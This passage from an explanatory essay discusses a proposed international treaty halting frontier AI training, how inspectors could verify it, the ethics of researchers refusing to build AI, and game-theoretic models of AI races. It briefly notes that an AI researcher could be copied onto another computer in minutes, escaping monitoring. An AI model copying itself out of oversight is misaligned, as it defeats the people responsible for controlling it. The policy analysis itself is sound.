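The central rule would ban training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The technical body could make exceptions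 for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored building. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their locations and serial numbers. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24, so an owner of fewer chips could do little harm with them in a reasonable time. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the council could cap annual production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

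A limit on computing alone would gradually fail, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to allow under monitoring and which to forbid. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of their proposal but see no way to do without it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

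If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the draft requires the council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models this clause, gives countries no right to refuse. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but requiring the suspect's consent is a serious weakness in a treaty between rivals.

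A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other countries could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They could also take these actions against countries that never signed. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

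### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, monitoring the chips governments know about, and finding the ones they don't.

Tracking new chips is easiest because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

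Inspectors at a declared data centre could watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras and measure their power use and network traffic. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so connecting them with slow cables would make large-scale training impractical while still letting them run models. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared data centres to work.

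Much of the equipment that would make this less intrusive does not exist yet, so until it does, a treaty would depend heavily on inspectors in data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments could already use physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records and measurements of electricity use. Software that recognises AI training from such signals has reached 95% accuracy, but only where the operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained and remote off-switches all still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop built-in meters and another four years to get them into enough chips. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit chips in one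 or two years once the designs exist. Rather than monitoring individual chips, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a whole cluster, as raw evidence of what the cluster did.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on training because existing models couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. Models now do a growing share of AI research, so inspectors would also need to know what permitted models were working on. Scher and colleagues warned that this could become harder, or even impossible, if capabilities kept advancing before a treaty began.

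### What could stay hidden

Hidden chips are the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing a chip's owner doesn't always reveal its location, either. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers only 15% of the chips.

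Satellites can find a site with about 10,000 H100s fairly reliably, because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A government might hide a larger site by disguising it, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

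How much this matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Aguirre would ban training above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The times below scale up Scher and colleagues' estimate for 16 chips. They assume that large clusters are just as efficient, so they somewhat understate how long a violator would need.

| Size of hidden site, in H100s | How visible it is | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to perform 10^27 operations |
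|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it unless someone disguises it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

Violations of Aguirre's limit are therefore much easier to detect than violations of MIRI's, which is lower. Breaking Aguirre's limit within a few months would take a site that is very hard to hide, while breaking MIRI's would take only a shipping container of hardware. MIRI's limit is safer in another way, though, because a model trained slightly above it would probably still be far from superintelligence.

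Neither limit would stay adequate for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

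A halt meant to last for decades therefore depends on the research restrictions, which are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every group working with so few chips. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect.

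Scher lists 28 ways to check on researchers, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, auditors inside companies, AI that reviews their code, and sting operations. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which makes monitoring them more manageable. He also expects that most researchers and investors would obey the law, and guesses that effort on such research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress fell to a tenth of its current speed, the six years above would become about sixty.

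Scher stresses that this guess is informal, and progress may not fall in proportion to effort. It also matters whether the researchers are humans or AI systems. A government can interview a human scientist, but an AI researcher can be copied onto another computer in minutes. However, few people would object to monitoring an AI system far more closely than would be decent with a person.

### How long a pause could hold

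Even a treaty that both sides are keeping could become less stable over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country tolerates the risk that the other will cheat because it expects to detect cheating in time to respond. But if companies keep buying chips during the pause, a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it cheated two years later.

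As the time to respond shrinks, each side needs closer monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth signing. These figures assume that compute doubles every six months, so they aren't forecasts. They do suggest that the production cap in MIRI's draft might be one of its most important clauses, though it looks minor. Without it, even a five-year pause like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed could be hard to sustain.

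### Whether people want it

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. They suggest starting with easier steps, such as setting up a hotline between American and Chinese officials, exchanging data-centre locations and giving advance notice of large training runs.

Public opinion is more favourable to restraint in general. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll report is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But people who think so might want pacing, stricter rules or a halt, and their answer doesn't show what they would give up for any of these. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but notes little data from most other countries. A treaty would need the Chinese government's agreement above all, and American polls don't show whether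 it would agree.

According to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire, voters in ten American states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These results show that AI companies can lose a vote when the harms of AI are visible and local, but they are weak evidence of support for a treaty. Someone who objects to higher electricity bills may be content for the company to build in another county, where it could train the same model. MIRI's draft would also leave most data centres running existing models, so it would do little for a town worried about its water. Campaigners for a halt may find allies among these voters, but would still have to persuade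 them about superintelligence.

### Power, force and the way out

An organisation that knows where every large cluster is, reads training code and keeps track of researchers could be very useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

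This is a good reply to someone who expects developers to solve the control problem. It is less useful to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a superintelligence built with current methods would obey nobody. Their better answer is that surveillance is bad, but people can survive it and later undo it. Safeguards such as narrow legal powers and public reporting could also make abuse less likely, though it is hard to see who would impose them on the two governments that run the council.

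A more immediate danger is that enforcing the treaty against China or the United States could mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. The draft obliges its members not to treat a justified Protective Action as a provocation, but a government that has already broken the treaty may not keep that promise while it is under attack. Scher and colleagues reply that clear threats deter violations and that leaders who understood the danger would act with or without such a clause. That is plausible for a small country acting alone, but between the great powers the treaty would have to depend mainly on each side believing that superintelligence would kill its own people too.

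A more drastic treaty could reduce the need for force by destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, which would leave plenty of time for diplomacy. Their own proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

It is also unclear how a halt would end. Finke examined eight major agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. For AI, every obvious condition has a flaw. Experts may disagree about whether the danger has passed. A period without accidents would prove little about stronger models, and anyone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an accident. If the treaty expired on a known date, companies would spend the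 last years preparing to race.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Countries could leave with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Such a treaty would be easier to sign than MIRI's draft, which has no expiry date. But if researchers had made little progress after five years, one impatient government could refuse an extension and restart the race.

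Aguirre accepts that a halt would delay cures but thinks the loss is smaller than it looks, because biologists and doctors with good AI tools could achieve much of what people hope to get from superintelligence. He also argues that if humanity waits and later learns to build superintelligence safely, nearly everyone can still enjoy the benefits, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent. This depends on governments lifting the ban once it is safe to do so. MIRI's draft leaves that decision to a council on which either the United States or China could veto it.

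## Refusing to build when others would build anyway

Few people who work on AI can bring about a treaty, but each can decide whether to keep working on it. A researcher who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone may still see no point in quitting, because the company would hire somebody else.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The excuse is that it would be better if nobody built this, but if I don't build it someone else will, so my building it makes no difference. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this excuse through the example of a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better to drop the research, and is right that another scientist would take the job. Glover notes that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or a torturer,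 since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs.

He can't dismiss it, though, because he thinks consequences decide what people ought to do. According to the Pomona College course notes *Making No Difference* (2021), his view implies that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He replies that people often mistake a small difference for none.

In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice what any one bandit takes, but the village still loses a hundred lunches. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. Elections are different, because an extra vote for a candidate who has already won adds nothing.

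Each AI researcher may bring the arrival of superintelligence slightly closer. But one researcher's choice may not affect whether it is ever built, just as one more vote doesn't change an election that one side has already won.

Glover also considers the other effects of refusing. The weapons scientist could do more useful research, which whoever takes the job instead might not have bothered to look for. A refusal on principle can make colleagues think less of weapons work, and it lets the scientist campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and deliberately working slowly would mean lying for years, and Glover doubts that most people could confine the lying to one part of their lives. But he accepts that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to take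 the job.

Even if the excuse that others would build AI anyway works, it gives nobody a reason to build it. If a researcher's work makes no difference, the choice between building and refusing comes down to things like salary. Drago complains that people use inevitability to feel blameless for speeding up a harmful technology. Many people at AI companies also believe they are doing good, which is different from being blameless.

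### Harm that several people do together

Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit (1984) thinks it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argues in *Reasons and Persons* that an act that makes nothing worse by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he attributes the harm only to the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

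Frontier companies could end up in the same position as the gunmen. Suppose three companies each built an uncontrollable superintelligence at about the same time, and any one of these systems would have been fatal by itself. On this view, none of the companies could excuse itself by pointing to the other two.

The rule is harder to apply to employees. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and needs at least 800 to carry on. It would have to stop if 201 of them refused, but any 201 would be enough, so there is no single smallest group to hold responsible. Parfit noticed the same problem in a case where five people stand on a platform to save trapped miners when four would have been enough. He concluded that the rule needed an addition.

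Another of Parfit's cases better fits a replacement who is still waiting for the job and hasn't done anything yet. A rescuer can save one person's life or another person's arm, and knows that somebody else will certainly save the life. The rescuer should save the arm, because that is the only choice that leaves anyone better off. By the same reasoning, a researcher with an identical replacement does no extra harm by training models. It also follows that a safety researcher with an identical replacement does no extra good, so people can't use the argument to excuse training models while taking full credit for safety work.

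Four years later, Parfit changed his mind about groups. In the rough draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what people do together. A group can still do worse than it might have done, but individuals make the decisions. Each should choose the act with the best expected results, given what they have reason to believe about the others.

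This restores the excuse, but only for someone who is sure that others would carry on. If a company sees a one-in-ten chance that its rivals would stop if it stopped first, its decision to continue carries a tenth of the expected harm of any disaster they would cause together, which for extinction is hundreds of millions of lives.

According to the New Statesman (2026), the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in the belief that Nazi Germany was close to having one, but Germany had no comparable project under way. AI companies, by contrast, know that their rivals exist because they can use each other's products. They know much less about what those rivals would do if one company stopped, since none has stopped for long.

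### A replacement who is 90% as good

Most replacements are imperfect, so a refusal can delay the work even when the company hires someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten equally productive researchers would reach some dangerous result in 1,000 days. If one refuses to join and the company hires someone 90% as productive, the team works at 99% of the original speed and takes about ten days longer. If the company never filled the place, the delay would be about 111 days.

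In a team of 1,000, the same refusal would delay the result by about two and a half hours. But if 100 of the 1,000 refused and the company replaced each of them in the same way, the result would again come ten days later. Each would be responsible for a hundredth of the delay, just as each bandit was responsible for a hundredth of the beans.

A rival can shorten this delay. If another company would reach the result on day 1,004, the refusal delays it by only four days. The person hired instead has also left a job, and if that job was at a rival AI company, part of the lost work comes out of the rival's project.

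Now suppose that every 100 days of delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, because safety researchers use the time. A ten-day delay then lowers it by 0.1 points. If the replacement is just as careful as the first researcher, refusing makes the world slightly safer. But if the replacement overlooks faults that the first researcher would have caught, and this adds 0.3 points, refusing raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 points overall. The two effects cancel out when the overlooked faults add 0.1 points, which nobody could measure in practice.

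Whether a researcher should leave depends heavily on their role. Someone who decides whether a model is safe enough to release can do a lot of good by being careful. A researcher who only makes training faster has fewer chances to do good, and so probably has a better case for leaving, especially if they are unusually talented.

Some AI researchers are hard to replace. Drago says that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another $500 million. But he was writing in 2025, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research, so a company that loses a researcher may fill part of the gap with more compute.

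### Refusing whatever the outcome

Some people would refuse to build AI even if they calculated that staying in the job would do more good. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. On this view, what a person takes part in matters as well as the outcome.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended something similar with a case that Glover discusses. Soldiers about to shoot twenty captives tell a passing visitor that if he shoots one, the rest will go free. Williams denies that the answer is obvious, though he doesn't say the visitor should refuse. He thinks a person who treats his own horror at killing as just another bad consequence to weigh has lost his integrity.

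Glover replies that the visitor would be keeping his hands clean while other people suffered for it. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover can admire a person who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but he still thinks refusing would be wrong.

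His objection has much less force against a researcher whose replacement would be just as careful. Refusing then harms nobody else, so the researcher can follow his or her conscience. If the replacement would be careless, the case is closer to the visitor's. But the visitor knows that nineteen more people will die if he refuses than if he accepts, while the researcher can only guess what a stranger would overlook.

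### The same argument for a whole company

Anthropic's founders applied this reasoning to a company. Amodei writes that by building AI carefully, publishing safety methods and arguing for regulation, Anthropic could make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without the company. Showing this would take evidence that, besides making Claude safe, Anthropic made its rivals more careful or governments stricter by enough to outweigh any effect it had in speeding up the race.

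Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but some evidence would bear on the claim. Anthropic's case would be stronger if rivals had adopted costly safety practices that they weren't already planning, and had kept them when money was tight. It would be weaker if OpenAI or Google had brought forward a training run or raised its spending because of Claude. Release dates are weak evidence of this because every company was speeding up anyway. Internal plans from before and after a major Claude release would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

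The choices that have cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model, are good evidence that it means what it says. But a company can make sacrifices and still speed up the whole industry.

It's also unclear what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders quit OpenAI in 2021, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Had they stayed, they might have made OpenAI more cautious, or just faster. Some of Anthropic's investors would probably have put their money into OpenAI, and others might not have invested in AI at all.

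Amodei fears leaving AI to authoritarian powers. That is a reasonable objection to a whole country refusing to build it, but a poor reason for Anthropic to keep building, because its American rivals OpenAI and Google would be the first to gain if it stopped.

Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the founding argument. Several companies can believe this about themselves, but they can't all be right. If each keeps building to protect the world from the others, together they may create the race they all fear.

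### What refusals have achieved

Jacob Coxon heard this argument while working at Anthropic. His resignation on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention than any before it. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years on pretraining research. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. In posts quoted in Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

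Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Jan Leike's similar warning when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Paddo attributes the difference to colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A *Wall Street Journal* interview with Coxon, published 18 minutes before he posted, also helped.

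Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for a slower pace. His essay gives two reasons other than the resignation, the Hugging Face break-in and the speed at which AI had begun to improve itself. He then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Anthropic had already paused some training in August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed the July letter by September. The day after the posts, Senator Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, but paddo says he was already drafting it before they appeared.

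Coxon probably made the warning harder to ignore, but he had less control over how people interpreted it. In Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, Amodei recalls Coxon describing Anthropic as the most responsible player and says he was criticizing the industry as a whole. In his posts, Coxon did credit Anthropic with understanding the stakes, but he also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

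Earlier refusals had very different results. Anthropic's founders left one AI company and started another, which now competes with it at the frontier. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, according to Biosafety Now's *Nuclear Parallels*. His colleagues finished the bomb without him, and he went on to campaign against nuclear weapons.

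Some scholars and workers refuse to use AI at all. Losing one customer matters very little to a large company, but the excuse that someone else would take the customer's place mostly fails. When a researcher leaves, the company advertises the job, whereas nobody takes out a subscription because a professor cancelled hers. Her refusal has a small effect that is unlikely to be cancelled out, like that of a bandit who leaves his beans on the plates. It may also make it easier for colleagues to refuse, an effect Glover had in mind when he wrote that "acts of moral independence" weaken social pressure on others.

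### When to leave and when to stay

A resignation is most convincing when the person knows something outsiders don't and gives up a lot to say it. Coxon reportedly left before he received any of his Anthropic shares. Even so, the public had little way to check his account of private conversations until Hubinger and others backed him up. Their word carried weight because they still worked there. Glover worried that someone who took a job while campaigning against it would look like a hypocrite. Hubinger may look like one to some people, but a critic with no connection to Anthropic couldn't have confirmed what its staff believe.

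Employees who want to bargain need to make their demand before they leave, because afterwards they have no work to withhold. A single researcher can seldom force a company to change course, but Parfit describes a way for people to act together without anyone having to go first, in which each promises to do something on condition that the others promise too. Researchers could pledge to stop work on recursive self-improvement unless their company met a stated condition, such as giving outside evaluators full access. The pledge would take effect only once enough people had signed. If researchers at rival companies signed as well, fewer people would be available to replace those who stopped work.

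Coxon made a similar appeal when he asked researchers whether they should quietly keep working because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". They may not have long to call for those conditions, since their threat to stop work gets weaker as AI takes over more of that work.

Resignations are most likely to backfire when careful people leave quietly. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior its employees are, the more worried they tend to be. If worry drives people out, the company could lose those with the most power to delay a dangerous training run, and the public would get no warning. But careful employees protect people only if they can change what the company does. If managers always overrule them, the company would lose only the reassurance of having them on staff, because it would make the same decisions with less careful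 replacements.

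## Does competition force developers to race?

If each AI company keeps going because its rivals would continue without it, the companies will race even if all of them would rather go slower. Whether they have to race depends on how much each gains by racing, how much danger the race adds, and what each expects the others to do.

Game theory offers two models of competition between developers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each party prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and races if it doesn't. Axios called the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma in July 2026. In their letter that same week, the employees complained of pressure not to slow down alone, which fits either model.

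### One choice at two levels of danger

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate two equally capable developers competing for a prize. If both pace or both race, each gets half. If one races alone, it gets 90% and the other gets 10%. A developer's payoff is its share multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens. When both pace, the chance of disaster is 5%, so each developer's payoff is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

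| What the developers do | Less dangerous race (30% chance of disaster if one races, 50% if both do) | More dangerous race (60% if one races, 80% if both do) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.475 each | 0.475 each |
| One races alone | 0.63 for the racer, 0.07 for the other | 0.36 for the racer, 0.04 for the other |
| Both race | 0.25 each | 0.10 each |

The less dangerous race is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival paces, a developer gets 0.63 by racing and 0.475 by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 0.25 by racing and 0.07 by pacing. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.25, about half of the 0.475 each would get if both paced.

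If both developers slow down in the more dangerous race, each gets a payoff of 0.475. Racing instead would reduce a developer's payoff to 0.36, so neither has a reason to break the slowdown. But if one developer races, the other gets 0.10 by racing too and only 0.04 by slowing down. Joint slowdown and joint racing are therefore both stable, which makes this an assurance game.

Racing alone earns 0.9 × (1 − d1), where d1 is the chance of disaster when one developer races. When d1 is about 0.47, this equals the 0.475 that each developer earns if both slow down. Below that point, a developer should race whatever its rival does. Above it, a developer should still race if it is certain its rival will, but it would keep to a slowdown if it trusted its rival to do the same. So even when each developer acting alone should race, the two may still be able to slow down together.

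The 47% threshold is far higher than the chance of disaster most people at AI companies would give. But it falls to about 32% if a lone racer gets 70% of the prize instead of 90%. The table also treats a disaster as no worse than losing the prize. That may be roughly true for a company's shareholders, but its executives would presumably consider their own deaths worse. If a disaster counts as a loss ten times the size of the whole prize, the threshold falls to about 8.5%.

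Someone who weighs disaster that heavily may have a reason to pace even when a rival races. Suppose one racer makes a disaster 10% likely and a second makes it 20% likely. If a disaster is as bad as losing ten prizes, pacing against a racing rival has an expected payoff of −0.91, compared with −1.6 for joining the race. Racing would be better only if joining raised the chance of disaster by less than about 3.5 percentage points. A company could also race if it believed, as Anthropic does, that its own care would make the whole race safer.

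### Choosing how careful to be

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

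Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both start with complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, and winning is worth 1, so it gains 0.01. It also loses 0.005, because the cut adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Both teams therefore cut their precautions. As they become less safe, winning is worth less, until at s = 0.5 a further cut gains nothing and the chance of disaster is 50%.

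With n uninformed teams, each team's level of precaution is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the importance of natural ability and e is the enmity between teams. If µ is 2, two teams no longer gain by cutting precautions. Halving the enmity instead has the same effect. Adding competitors raises the risk of disaster. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero for two uninformed teams and 60% for five.

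Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak risks cutting precautions. When every team's capability is public, the stronger team takes that risk if its rival is close behind. At e = 1, its safety level equals its lead, up to 1, so a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety. This supports Amodei's view that a company with a large lead can give up some of it to take precautions. It also suggests that showing rivals how close they are could be harmful.

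However, teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another. Real companies can speed up or slow down in response to a rival, and that changes the effect of information.

### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate, more slowly than a racing firm. There is no danger while safety research can handle the leading firm's capability. Once it can't, the risk depends on how far the leader has gone past that limit, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

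The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm. If the hazard of racing is below 0.5 on the model's scale, no slowdown can last. Between 0.5 and 1, joint racing and joint pacing are both stable. Above 1, permanent joint racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the follower never does. Only the leader can cause a disaster in this model, so its slowdown protects both firms until the follower catches up.

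In the middle range, pacing can last because each firm knows that breaking the slowdown will start a race. A leader that slows down for a rival that will never reciprocate earns less than it would by racing, but the difference is surprisingly small. At a hazard of 0.9, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races.

The threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if the other firm would notice it soon enough. A firm that secretly returns to full speed gains a lead proportional to how long its internal models stay hidden. If firms doing safety research advance at half of racing speed, hiding progress for six months would produce a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. When the danger is only moderate, a long enough delay in detection makes pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten that delay.

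This doesn't contradict the earlier finding about information, because firms learn different things in the two models. A leader is tempted to cut precautions when it knows that a rival is close behind, but pacing is safer for a firm that knows its rival is still pacing too. Evaluators could report whether a company has kept to its promised speed without revealing how capable its next model is or how it was built.

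Faster checks can still backfire when trust is limited. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which two firms can each stop only once, and each suspects that the other may never stop. If trust is low, neither firm stops and disaster is certain. If trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels, a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, the race continues. Even faster detection solves this problem, because a firm that stops first can expect its rival to follow almost at once.

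*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how the size of the leader's advantage affects whether countries race, assuming a 15% chance that racing causes a catastrophe. When rivals are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race. When both fear it more, they may face an assurance game, in which each would rather pause if the other does too. At very high levels of concern, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses but the country behind races, hoping to overtake it. The paper defends a ban on superintelligence, which Anthony Aguirre, one of its seven authors, supports. But not all of the model's results favour that side, since the American companies are close enough together to be in the range where racing is most tempting.

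Having more companies can also make racing irrational for the group. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. They suggest that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments could sometimes help. Mergers would reduce the number of racers but would also leave fewer people in control of the technology.

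Governments can also change what companies gain by racing. In the less dangerous race in the first table, a penalty worth a fifth of the prize would lower a lone racer's payoff from 0.63 to 0.43, and each company's payoff when both race from 0.25 to 0.05. Each company would then do better by pacing, whatever its rival did. No authority can fine the United States or China, so an agreement between them would have to rely on each side's fear of how the other would respond if it broke the agreement. That fear would not deter a side that expected to win so completely that its rival could never respond.

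These models also simplify the developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that it leaves out other countries and private companies that may join the race, and that it treats the speed of safety learning as fixed. Developers can change that speed by moving staff to safety work, and in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Racing might also speed up safety research by producing better AI assistants for it.

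People also don't always respond to risk as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe moves, which advanced them one step, and unsafe moves, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

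The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and expected their general attitude to risk to matter, but the data supported neither prediction. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they found that players took more risks when they fell behind. When two players were level and one made an unsafe move, the odds that the other, who had just played safe, would respond with an unsafe move rose by about 80%. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people would act if a mistake could kill everybody. But it suggests that warnings about danger may affect a developer less than seeing a rival pull ahead.

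### The Manhattan trap

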